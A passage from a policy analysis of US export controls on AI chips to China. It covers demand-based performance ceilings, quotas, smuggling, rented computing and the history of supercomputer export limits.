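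Congress could fix this by having BIS add up production starting with the most powerful chip. The reference would be the highest performance level at which chips of that level or above together met 25% of demand. On Epoch AI's figures, the 910C alone would not meet 25% of either demand figure, but the 910C and both 950s together would. The ceiling would therefore be 8,800 TPP in both cases, and BIS would not need to decide whether the 950PR and 950DT were the same product.

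The requirement that chips be "physically fabricated" in China creates another problem, because a chip's parts can come from several countries. Some 910Cs contain logic dies from TSMC. BIS would presumably exclude those and count the ones with SMIC dies, so it would need to know how many of each Huawei made. If the memory also had to be Chinese, even fewer would count. IFP estimated that China could make enough high-bandwidth memory for 275,000 910Cs in 2026. A 910C built entirely from Chinese parts would then qualify only if total demand were 1.1 million chips or less.

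### How the ceiling changes demand

The number of chips that Chinese companies order depends partly on which ones they can get. They ordered so many H200s because the US had agreed to sell them. Under a ceiling that excluded the H200, those orders would disappear from the records, though the companies would still need the computing power.

An example with invented numbers shows how the test could undo its own result. Suppose output of the best Chinese chip is 500,000 a year, and demand is 1.8 million while US chips are banned and 2.5 million when some are legal.

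| Year | US chips | Demand | Chinese chip's share | Result for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | banned | 1.8 million | 28% | sales allowed |
| 2 | allowed up to the ceiling | 2.5 million | 20% | sales banned |
| 3 | banned | 1.8 million | 28% | sales allowed |

China's ability to make chips doesn't change during the three years. The rule against lowering the ceiling might prevent the ban in the third year, because it applies "in no case" with only one exception. But the bill also requires a policy of denial whenever no chip qualifies, and it doesn't specify which rule takes priority. Chinese companies deciding whether to build on Nvidia's software would have to plan for both outcomes.

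Demand could also move the other way, since buyers need fewer chips when each one does more work. And Beijing can lower recorded demand by telling companies not to order American chips, which would make a Huawei chip more likely to qualify. Basing the test on a fixed number of chips, which Congress could raise as the market grew, would avoid these problems.

The 25% test also fits badly with the bill's stated aim of crowding Chinese chips out of their own market. US companies could sell only after a Chinese chip had won a large share. Even then, as much as three-quarters of demand might be unmet, in which case moderate imports would add to China's computing power without displacing Chinese chips. The bill would keep American hardware from Chinese developers when Chinese supply was smallest and they needed it most, so the test does more to limit China's computing power than to keep its developers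 on US platforms.

### Whether a 10% margin would win buyers

The earlier estimate that a 10% margin covers a risk premium of about 16% assumes that the US chip costs 14% more than the 910C and does 1.2 times as much useful work per unit of rated performance. The result depends heavily on the second assumption:

| Useful work per unit of rated performance, compared with the 910C | Largest acceptable risk premium with a 10% margin | Margin needed to cover a 25% premium |
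|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | 43% |
| 1.2 | 16% | 19% |
| 1.26 | 22% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 45% | none |

The 1.26 comes from the DeepSeek researchers' comparison of the 910C with the H100. At that level, a 10% margin is slightly less than a buyer with a 25% risk premium would need. For large training runs, where Huawei's software has caused the most trouble, the true advantage may be higher and a 10% margin may be enough. Nvidia could also charge less. If its chip cost the same as the 910C, the acceptable premium would rise from 16% to 32%.

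A small margin looks worse for inference. IFP found that the H200 offers 32% more memory bandwidth per dollar than the 910C. A chip with only 10% more bandwidth than the 910C, at the same 14% higher price, would offer about 4% less per dollar. Huawei's inference software has also improved, so Nvidia would probably have to cut its price to win inference customers.

A more practical difficulty is that Nvidia has no chip near a ceiling based on the 910C. The A100, released in 2020, would fit under the ceiling, but it has only 42% of the 910C's TPP. A new chip designed to match the ceiling would have no quota, because the bill, like the January rule, ties a product's exports to its US sales.

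The H200 would become eligible once the 960DT qualified, but its TPP would then be about 1% lower than the 960DT's and its memory bandwidth half as high. If the two chips cost the same and Nvidia kept its 1.2 advantage, a buyer training models could accept a risk premium of about 19% on the H200, compared with 39% when the alternative is the 910C. A buyer running finished models would have little reason to choose the H200.

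Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 also counts against a small margin. Chinese officials would have less need for a chip only 10% better than one Huawei already made in large numbers. They might still allow some imports while Huawei's chips were scarce, but those sales would probably end when the shortage did.

A 10% margin is therefore probably too small to keep developers on US platforms once they can get enough Chinese chips. A margin of 20% to 30% would be more likely to keep them, if Nvidia could sell a chip designed for it. The larger margin need not increase China's total computing power. A chip rated 30% above the Chinese reference has 18% more TPP than one rated 10% above it, so BIS could offset the difference by licensing 15% fewer chips.

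## Limiting the number of chips as well as their performance

A performance ceiling limits how much computing power each chip adds, but not how many chips a buyer can order. The government can offset a higher ceiling by granting fewer licences only if it controls how many chips go to China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered how many H200s to sell a more important decision than whether to sell them, and expected sales in the millions to put the US lead at risk. Releasing licences slowly, as the administration did for the Middle East, might raise Nvidia's market share in China without giving up the US lead.

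Older chips are still powerful in large numbers. In December 2025, IFP found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Developers have used each recent generation to train leading models for about four years on average, so a ceiling that allows only last-generation chips still allows chips that can train such models.

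### A share of US sales

The January 2026 rule caps China's purchases of each product at half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers, measured in TPP. Every H200 has the same TPP, so an exporter can sell China at most one H200 for every two it has shipped to US customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that applicants must report those US shipments when they apply.

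Nvidia doesn't publish its US sales of each chip, so analysts have to estimate the cap. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and assumes that 2 million of them were H200s. It also assumes that 85% of the H200s went to US customers, because the US has about that share of the AI compute outside China. That puts US sales at 1.7 million and the cap, which is half of US sales, at 850,000.

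| Estimate | US sales | Exports allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, H200s only | 1.7 million | 850,000 |
| CNAS, H200s and AMD's MI325X | 1.8 million H200 equivalents | 890,000 H200 equivalents |
| McGuire, H200s only | 2 million | 1 million |
| McGuire, H200s and H100s | 4 million | 2 million |

CNAS calculates that exports could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the administration licensed every chip that now qualifies. It thinks this is unlikely because the government's 25% charge applies only to the H200 and MI325X.

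McGuire estimates that a million H200s would increase the compute China installs in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. This implies that Chinese chip output would equal 400,000 H200s. CNAS uses almost the same figure, 390,000, the average of two forecasts from 2025. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* also finds that 890,000 chips would produce an increase of more than 250%.

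These percentages now look too high. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is equal to about 880,000 H200s, so a million H200s would add about 115%. The cap would still allow China to more than double its new compute for the year.

The cap will grow very little, because Nvidia's customers now buy newer chips. Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). In effect, the rule gives China a one-time allowance of about a million H200s. CNAS notes that total US compute has been roughly tripling each year, so the US lead would widen again if exports stopped at that allowance.

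The allowance would be far larger if BIS extended the same formula to chips that Americans are still buying in large numbers. A 50% share of every product would give China half as much new compute as the US before counting any Chinese chips. AI Frontiers objects to the formula for this reason. The cap also takes no account of what China already has, so it would allow the same number of H200s even if Huawei's output doubled or smugglers had already delivered a million chips.

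By May 2026 the government had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, enough to use up the allowance as CNAS calculated it, though Beijing has let in far fewer.

### What unlimited sales could do

Before the rule came out, IFP estimated how much of the AI compute produced in 2026 the US and China would each obtain if the US exported H200s with no limit on quantity. The estimates exclude chips already installed. IFP's nine export scenarios differ in how strong Chinese demand is and whether chipmakers can expand supply.

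IFP adapted the scenarios from its earlier study of the B30A, the half-speed Blackwell chip. It kept Chinese spending the same but assumed that the money would buy only 70% as much compute, because H200s offer less training performance per dollar. It also assumed that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies and that smugglers would bring in some Blackwells.

The results depend on whether American companies can use the extra FP4 speed of their Blackwells:

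| Scenario | US advantage if developers use FP8 | US advantage if they use FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| Unlimited H200s, most favourable case for the US | 4.0 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Unlimited H200s, least favourable case | 1.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

IFP's summary gives a single range for unlimited sales, from 6.7 down to 1.2, which combines the best FP4 result with the worst FP8 result. The body gives 1.3 for the lower figure, a difference too small to matter. One sentence in the body gives a range of 4.0 to 1.3 if American companies use FP4 at scale, but the next gives 6.7 to 2.1 for the same condition. The first sentence is evidently missing the word "not", because FP4 can only help the side with more Blackwells.

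Without exports, using FP4 raises the US advantage from 21 to about 50. IFP treats about 70% of new US compute as able to use 4-bit numbers, and a B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so total US compute rises by a factor of about 0.3 + 0.7 × 3, or 2.4. With exports, FP4 raises the US advantage by a factor of only about 1.6 or 1.7, because China's smuggled Blackwells benefit from it too.

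These scenarios show how little a performance ceiling protects the US lead when quantity is unlimited, but they are poor forecasts for the January rule, which limits quantity. If three-quarters of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 go to the US, it will get about 17 million, or 19 times Huawei's output. Adding a million H200s to China's side would cut the ratio to about 9 to 1. Exports under the January cap could therefore halve the US advantage in new compute, but it would remain well above the 1.3 to 4.0 range.

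The scenarios also leave out Beijing's rationing, but a US policy that relied on Beijing to limit the number of chips would fail if Beijing changed its policy.

### Ratios between national totals

A ratio limits China's total compute, including compute from chips it makes itself. As AI Frontiers describes Moolenaar's 2025 proposal to hold China to 10% of America's compute, chip sales would stop when the US advantage fell below 10 to 1 and resume when it rose again. AI Frontiers' own target of 8 or 9 to 1 is slightly looser. The 5% limit in Moolenaar's SCALE Act is much stricter, requiring a US advantage of 20 to 1.

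AI Frontiers estimates that the US has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, so China already has between 8% and 11% as much as the US. That exceeds the 5% limit even without new exports. BIS would therefore have to presume denial for every controlled chip, however high the performance ceiling was. The bill's method for setting a ceiling at 110% of China's best chip would have almost no effect until that percentage fell below the limit.

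The share would be even higher under the bill's own definitions. In the U.S. House draft, the adversaries' total includes hardware installed in China and the other countries of concern, plus hardware their companies can use remotely. The US total includes only hardware located in the US for use there, which excludes American companies' data centres abroad. IFP thought rented computing abroad could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026. If the range of 8% to 11% leaves this out, adding it would raise China's share to between 11% and 15%.

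The draft is also unclear about which remote hardware to count. It refers to hardware "accessible" to the restricted companies. If a cloud provider in Singapore has 50,000 chips and Chinese customers rent 5,000, BIS could count either number. Counting everything that Chinese companies could legally rent would make the 5% limit almost impossible to meet.

Rapid US growth could eventually bring the ratio below the limit. If US compute tripled each year and China's doubled, the US advantage would grow by half each year. It would reach 20:1 in 15 months from 12:1, or in two years from 9:1. In the meantime, the bill would do nothing to keep Chinese developers on US platforms. A presumption of denial allows exceptions, but relying on them would give Chinese buyers little reason to build on Nvidia's software.

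### From a ratio to a number of chips

To turn a target ratio into a quota, BIS would need an estimate of each country's total. The second condition introduced earlier then gives the number of permitted chips:

N = (f × A − C) / x

As before, A and C are the American and Chinese totals without the exports, f is the fraction that China may have, and x is the permitted chip's performance. If everything is measured in H200 equivalents and the permitted chip is the H200, x is 1.

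IFP estimated that the Hopper and Blackwell chips installed worldwide at the end of 2025 could perform 21.43 × 10²¹ FP8 operations per second. An H200 performs 1,979 × 10¹² operations per second, so the total equals 10.8 million H200s. CNAS cites Epoch AI's estimate that the US has 74.4% of the world's AI compute. At that share, the US would have about 8 million H200 equivalents.

If the current ratio is 10 to 1, China has 800,000. Under a target of 8 to 1, it could have 8 million / 8, or 1 million. The US could therefore export 200,000 H200s. The next table shows how this number changes with the target and with the estimate of the current ratio.

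| Target | Limit on China's total | Quota if the ratio is now 12 to 1 | Quota if it is 10 to 1 | Quota if it is 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 1,000,000 | 333,000 | 200,000 | 111,000 |
| 9 to 1 | 889,000 | 222,000 | 89,000 | none |
| 10 to 1 | 800,000 | 133,000 | none | none |
| 20 to 1 | 400,000 | none | none | none |

All of these quotas are well below the January cap. If China bought a million H200s on top of its existing 800,000, the US advantage would fall from 10:1 to about 4.4:1.

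The quotas are small differences between large, uncertain numbers. The high and low estimates of Huawei's 2025 production alone differ by about 600,000 chips. If those were all 910Cs, they would equal about 455,000 H200s, more than any quota in the table. The US total is also uncertain, because the figure of 8 million leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips, and Nvidia accounts for only 63% of new US compute in IFP's model. Scaling up to include the rest would raise the US total to 12.7 million H200 equivalents and the quota of 200,000 to about 320,000, assuming the ratio stayed at 10 to 1.

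Growth affects the quota even more. Suppose that the US total tripled to 24 million by the end of 2026, while Huawei added about 900,000 to China's 800,000, bringing China's total to 1.7 million. The quota would rise to 1.3 million H200s with a target of 8 to 1, or 700,000 with 10 to 1. The 5% limit would still bar all sales, because it would be only 1.2 million. A quota based on a year-old estimate could therefore be too low by a factor of six if the US total kept growing at that rate, or too high if China's factories improved faster than expected.

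The ceiling determines how many chips fit within the quota. A quota with the same total TPP as 200,000 H200s would allow 240,000 chips at 13,200 TPP, the level that the SCALE Act would set if the 910C were the reference chip, or 1.3 million H20s. But those H20s would have more than five times the total memory bandwidth of the H200s and would be far better at generating text. A quota that counts only TPP therefore has the same weakness as a ceiling that limits only TPP. BIS could avoid this by keeping a second total for memory bandwidth and stopping sales when either total reached its limit.

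A fixed number would be easier to administer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set one for a middle group of countries that did not include China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a cap on installed chips equal to roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100 equivalents did not count towards it. The government never enforced the rule and withdrew it in November 2026. Officials could apply a fixed quota to China without estimating either country's total, but they would still have to decide how large to make it, and they would need those estimates to know whether the US lead was shrinking.

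### What exports cost in American supply

Exports can also reduce the compute available to American companies. Exporters certify that sales to China won't delay US orders or divert factory capacity from them. BIS gave no method for checking these certifications, so IFP proposed one that treats existing stock separately from new production.

Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 and had made another 250,000 by March 2026. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing stock to China would deprive American buyers of chips. Few customers were still ordering Hoppers, the generation that includes the H200. But the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, which suggests that American companies still had uses for the chip. Nvidia was reportedly offering it to Chinese buyers for $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000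 on US online markets, and some American customers might have bought at the Chinese price. IFP recommends that BIS ask exporters for confidential data on orders and prices.

Producing new AI chips, by contrast, requires logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, all of which were scarce in 2026. TSMC said that demand for its most advanced production was about three times its capacity, and the three main memory makers had sold out for the year. In early March, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to its next generation, Rubin. This is good evidence that the H200s had been taking capacity from newer chips.

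Making H200s for China could delay production of B200s because both chips use the same type of memory stack. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so IFP estimates that 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 B200s. In FP8, each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so the delayed B200s would have provided about 1.7 times (0.75 × 2.3) as much computing power as the exported H200s. On this estimate, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for China by March could have delayed about 190,000 B200s.

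The calculation assumes that memory makers can't increase supply at all. It also applies less directly to Rubin, which uses a newer type of memory. Two of the three main suppliers make both types on the same production lines, so sustained production of H200s would affect Rubin significantly. A short run might not, because these suppliers plan output well in advance.

Diversion lowers the quota under a target ratio, because it shrinks the US total while China's grows:

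N = (f × A − C) / (1 + 1.7 × f)

With the earlier figures and a target of 8 to 1, the quota falls from 200,000 H200s to about 165,000. The change is modest because the US starts with ten times as much compute. The ratio depends mostly on what China gains, even though the US loses more in absolute terms.

If BIS enforced the supply condition strictly, exporters could ship only stock that American customers did not want, even if the 50% cap allowed more. CNAS doubts that exporters can credibly certify that new chips meet the condition while suppliers are sold out. It also notes that the rule protects only US customers, so Nvidia could divert chips from customers in allied countries without breaching it.

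### Smuggled chips

A quota on licensed sales does not cover the chips that reach China without a licence. In one case, investigators allege that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*. At $37,000 per chip, the unofficial per-chip price of H200 servers in late 2025, that would be about 68,000 H200s, or a third of the 200,000 permitted in the worked example. The actual number depends on which chips the servers contained. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that B300s, which the US has never approved for China, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

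Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total amount of smuggling. In IFP's export scenarios, smuggled Blackwells would have to make up about a fifth of China's new compute to explain how much FP4 changes the results. That figure is only a rough inference from the results, and it reflects IFP's assumption about future smuggling. AI Frontiers says officials can estimate smuggling with some confidence but admits that estimates vary widely.

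Legal sales might replace some smuggled chips. A company with a licence for H200s has less reason to pay a smuggler for the same chip, so part of each quota would add nothing to China's total number of chips. This is less true of smuggled Blackwells, which are better than any chip the US will license.

Some chips have also gone to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reports on questions in May about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Blackwells without the required licences through operations in countries such as Malaysia. BIS responded that the licence requirement had applied to such subsidiaries since November 2023. A count of exports to China would not include these chips, even though a Chinese company owned them.

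### Rented computing

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting computing power abroad. After BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of US AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers who could not buy the same chips.

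The practice appeared to be legal. The 2023 rule prohibited exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered rentals. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But in November 2026, BIS took the position that exporting chips for such rentals had been illegal since 2023.

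Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent are scarce. BIS gave none when it announced the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). If Chinese companies rent a quarter of their compute abroad, as IFP estimates, a domestic total of 1.7 million H200 equivalents would imply almost 570,000 more abroad. Counting those would cut the end-of-2026 quota in the worked example from 1.3 million H200s to about 730,000.

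Investors may expect the amount to grow much larger. The low end of Jefferies' forecast for Nvidia's lost revenue under the November rule is $44 billion. The H200's $27,000 price and current rental rates suggest that a B300 costs about $49,000, so $44 billion would buy about 900,000 B300s. In FP8, those would match 2 million H200s, more than China's domestic total in the example. This is an upper estimate, because some of the forecast loss may come from other parts of the rule and some of the revenue would have paid for networking equipment. It still suggests that rented chips could soon matter more than licensed exports.

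### The limit of 12 million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set the November limit at 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a unit by sharing resources and balancing work. An operator therefore can't avoid it by dividing a large cluster among nearby buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers who train or supply models for Chinese companies, even if those companies never rent a chip themselves.

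According to National Law Review, an operator of chips already installed abroad needs authorisation from BIS if it later starts providing Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount. Exporters have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

The limit is low for training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H200. A cluster of that size would be 2.7 times the limit. Nvidia's policy was far looser. According to Tom's Hardware, the company told data-centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers. Under that policy, an operator with 100,000 chips could have rented out 49,000 of them to Chinese companies.

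The limit does much less to restrict aggregate compute. A Chinese company could rent just under 12 million TPP at each of 100 unconnected data centres, for a total of about 75,000 H200s. It could not easily train one large model on them, since connecting the sites would bring their chips under a single limit. But it could run trained models at every site, because each request needs only a few chips.

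The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasoned that these systems don't pose the same threat. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could therefore rent many chips for recommendations. The same chips could train language models, so the operator would have to know not only who its customer was but what the customer was computing.

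Above the threshold, BIS reviews applications case by case, and the rule sets no countrywide maximum, so a lenient policy could leave rented computing almost unchanged. The rule's legal basis may also face a challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency believed it needed new authority from Congress to control rentals.

BIS could get some of the figures it needs for a national ratio from the licensing process. Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP must obtain licences by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or face future export restrictions. If BIS asked each applicant how many chips its Chinese customers used, it could subtract the total from the number available for export to China. It would still have to estimate the computing power that Chinese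 companies rent at sites below the threshold.

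## Revising the ceiling over time

A ceiling goes out of date as chips improve, so BIS also has to decide when and how to change it. The closest precedent is the US control on supercomputers. From the early 1990s, the government limited exports of these machines with a single performance number, which it raised almost a thousandfold in ten years.

### The supercomputer limit

The number was a computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated it from the speed of each processing unit, the length of the numbers it handled and, to a lesser extent, the machine's internal bandwidth. Like TPP, it was a theoretical peak based only on hardware.

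In 1991 the United States and Japan, then the main manufacturers, agreed on safeguards for exports of any computer above 195 MTOPS. Ordinary products soon exceeded that limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how a Silicon Graphics employee challenged President Clinton to raise it because her company's workstations were already above it. The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but settled for 1,500 after talks with Japan.

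The three researchers wrote their study for the Commerce and Defense departments. They argued that a threshold is defensible only if it lies between two bounds:

- The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that countries of concern can get anyway, either because sellers are too numerous to police or because those countries make it themselves.
- The upper bound is the least performance that would be enough for an important military use still out of those countries' reach.

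A limit below this range burdens sellers without stopping buyers from getting the hardware, and one above it allows the export of machines the control is meant to withhold. If every important use falls below the lower bound, no limit is worth having.

In mid-1995, Goodman and his co-authors put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 and another of operational uses, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, at about 10,000. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The range was narrowing so fast that they recommended a review at least every 12 months. They wrote that the government had tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up.

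In January 1996, the government set limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers in China, Russia and about 50 other countries. It left both unchanged for three and a half years. The table combines figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) with those in the rules themselves, including the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

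| Date announced | Limit for civilian buyers in China (MTOPS) | Increase | Months since last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 | | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times | 24 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times | 23 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times | 6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times | 7 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times | 4 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times | 12 |

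The limit doubled about once a year on average, but very unevenly. It stayed the same from early 1996 to mid-1999, then rose 27-fold in two and a half years. The last increase reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium processor, because a popular server with 32 Itaniums had a CTP of about 190,000 MTOPS. Officials seem to have set the limit to fit a product companies wanted to sell, much as BIS did with the H200 and MI325X in 2026.

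### Notice periods and audits

Congress tried to slow the increases with a law passed in November 1997. It required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before shipping any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to China and similar countries. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise this notification level, but only six months after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect US security.

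The waiting period applied to notification but not to licensing. In August 2000, the licensing limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but exporters had to keep reporting sales above 12,500 MTOPS until the following February. Until then, agencies could still stop individual sales, so the law gave each increase a trial period. In October 2000, Congress cut a notice period in the law to 60 days. The final MTOPS increase took effect on March 3, 2002 (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002), 60 days after President Bush announced it.

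The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly criticised the increases. In 1998, GAO questioned whether foreign competition justified them. US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in the countries concerned, and foreign suppliers did not appear to offer machines above 2,000 MTOPS there without restriction. In February 2000, GAO added that the executive branch had never clearly explained which security interests the limits protected.

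The harshest audit was GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). By then, engineers had used parts anyone could buy to link ordinary computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO also judged the President's reports to Congress inadequate because they covered only selected military uses. The reports relied on a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), in which Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had concluded that neither they nor the government knew enough to say which countries could use the machines productively.

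Others thought the limits were too high to begin with. The House Select Committee (1999), chaired by Christopher Cox, investigated technology transfers to China and warned that machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might help China exploit stolen nuclear warhead designs without further testing. The 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS was already within that range.

In April 2006, the government replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The new measure counts how many trillions of additions and multiplications a computer can perform per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. It gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

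According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), auditors could not find out why officials had chosen 0.75, because the officials had collected a great deal of data but had not recorded the steps that led them to that number. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 machines above the old limit, with extensive conditions, and 28 of them fell below the new one. The change of formula had therefore also loosened the control, although nobody could see this by comparing the two limits.

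GAO had also found fault with the President's justifications in 1999, 2000, 2001 and 2002, but the limit kept rising. The law required a report before each change but set no penalty for an inadequate one.

### Where the parallel with AI chips fails

Clusters weakened the supercomputer limit because it applied to single machines. A ceiling on single AI chips has the same weakness from the start, since developers always use the chips in clusters. Most of the differences between the two cases make a mistake in the AI ceiling more harmful.

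The supercomputer limit usually determined which exports officials reviewed. Under the 1996 rules, they generally approved licences for civilian buyers of computers above 7,000 MTOPS, so an outdated limit meant extra paperwork and delays for exporters. Today BIS presumes denial for chips above the ceiling, so an outdated ceiling usually blocks the sale.

Supercomputer controls also had to keep up with personal computers. Dozens of companies sold millions of PCs a year without knowing who would use them, and each improvement in PCs raised the lower bound. But the best AI chips come from a few designers and depend on a few factories, so their market is far easier to watch, although smugglers still get some chips to China. The lower bound for AI chips therefore depends mainly on what Chinese companies can make.

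The upper bound used in supercomputer controls hardly carries over to AI chips. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A country that has such a machine needs nothing faster for that job, and Goodman and colleagues note that the minimum computing power for a given problem tends to fall as software improves. AI developers have no similar point at which they have enough, because they use extra computing power for more experiments, larger models and more customers. Officials therefore have to decide what fraction of American computing power China may have, since they can't take an upper bound from a list of military uses.

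The commercial stakes are larger too. In 2004, China bought about 3% of US exports of computers and components. The H20 alone brought in about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in early 2025, so any revision now attracts far more lobbying.

### What delay costs

Suppose BIS ties the ceiling to a reference chip whose performance doubles every T years. After a delay of d years, the ceiling is too low by a factor of:

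2^(d / T)

Nvidia's growth rates show how much this can matter. Besides the 1.43-year doubling time for 16-bit speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years across all the data-centre chips in their study. If the reference chip improved at those rates:

| Age of the ceiling | Too low on speed by a factor of | Too low on memory bandwidth by a factor of |
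|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 6 months | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| 1 year | 1.62 | 1.23 |
| 2 years | 2.64 | 1.51 |

(For the best chip of each year, whose memory bandwidth improved faster, the one-year factor for bandwidth is about 1.3.)

The limits on speed and memory become outdated at different rates, so delaying a revision changes the kind of chip that the US exports as well as its quality. After a year's delay, the best permitted chip would have fallen much further behind on speed than on memory. Like the H20, it would be a poor choice for training but still a reasonable one for inference.

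A small margin doesn't last long. If the reference chip improved at Nvidia's rate, it would use up the SCALE Act's 10% margin on speed in about ten weeks, and on memory bandwidth in five to six months. For the rest of the year, Chinese buyers could get a better chip at home than the ceiling allowed. To keep a 10% lead on speed until the next yearly revision, BIS would have to start with a 79% margin. With the 910C as the reference, that would put the ceiling at about 21,500 TPP, slightly above the limit in the January 2026 rule.

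The time it takes to measure production adds to the delay. If BIS sets a yearly ceiling from production figures that are six months old, the ceiling is too low by a factor of 1.27 on the first day and 2.07 on the last day of the year.

Chinese chips may improve more slowly than this, and Huawei's progress has come in jumps. Its 950 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C, so a ceiling set from the 910C in early 2025 would still have been current in late 2026. Delays in revising the ceiling would matter most in 2027 and 2028, when Huawei plans to raise its highest TPP from 12,000 to 16,000 and then to 32,000.

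### Yearly, triggered and automatic revision

Those plans offer a way to test the different schedules. Suppose Huawei makes the 960DT in volume by September 2027 and the 960PR by March 2028, and BIS allows 10% above the best Chinese TPP. Leaving memory aside, a ceiling revised each January would stay at 13,200 until January 2028, rise to 17,600, and reach 35,200 only in January 2029. BIS would respond to the 960DT four months late and to the 960PR ten months late. During those ten months, the best permitted US chip would have about half the TPP of the best Chinese one.

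Revising the ceiling whenever a new Chinese chip reaches volume production would avoid that delay. But officials would have to decide when production of each chip had become large enough, and Nvidia would press them to decide early. Without a deadline, they could also avoid deciding. Officials did roughly that with supercomputers between 1996 and 1999, even though Clinton had decided in 1993 that the government should assess the controls periodically, as the Commerce Department recalled when it released the 1998 study.

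An automatic formula would remove most of this discretion. The idea is older than the MTOPS limits. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. The simplest index raises the ceiling by a set percentage each year, so everyone knows the limit years in advance.

The weakness of an index is that errors compound. If BIS raised the ceiling by 62% a year and Chinese chips improved by only 30%, the ceiling would be almost twice as high as intended after three years. The starting level matters just as much. If the government had doubled the supercomputer limit every 18 months, a common rule of thumb for the growth of computing power, the limit would have grown from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to about 20,000 by March 2002. Starting from 1,500 in 1994, it would have reached about 60,000 by the same date. Both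 are far below the 190,000 that the government chose, and they differ by a factor of three only because the index started at different levels.

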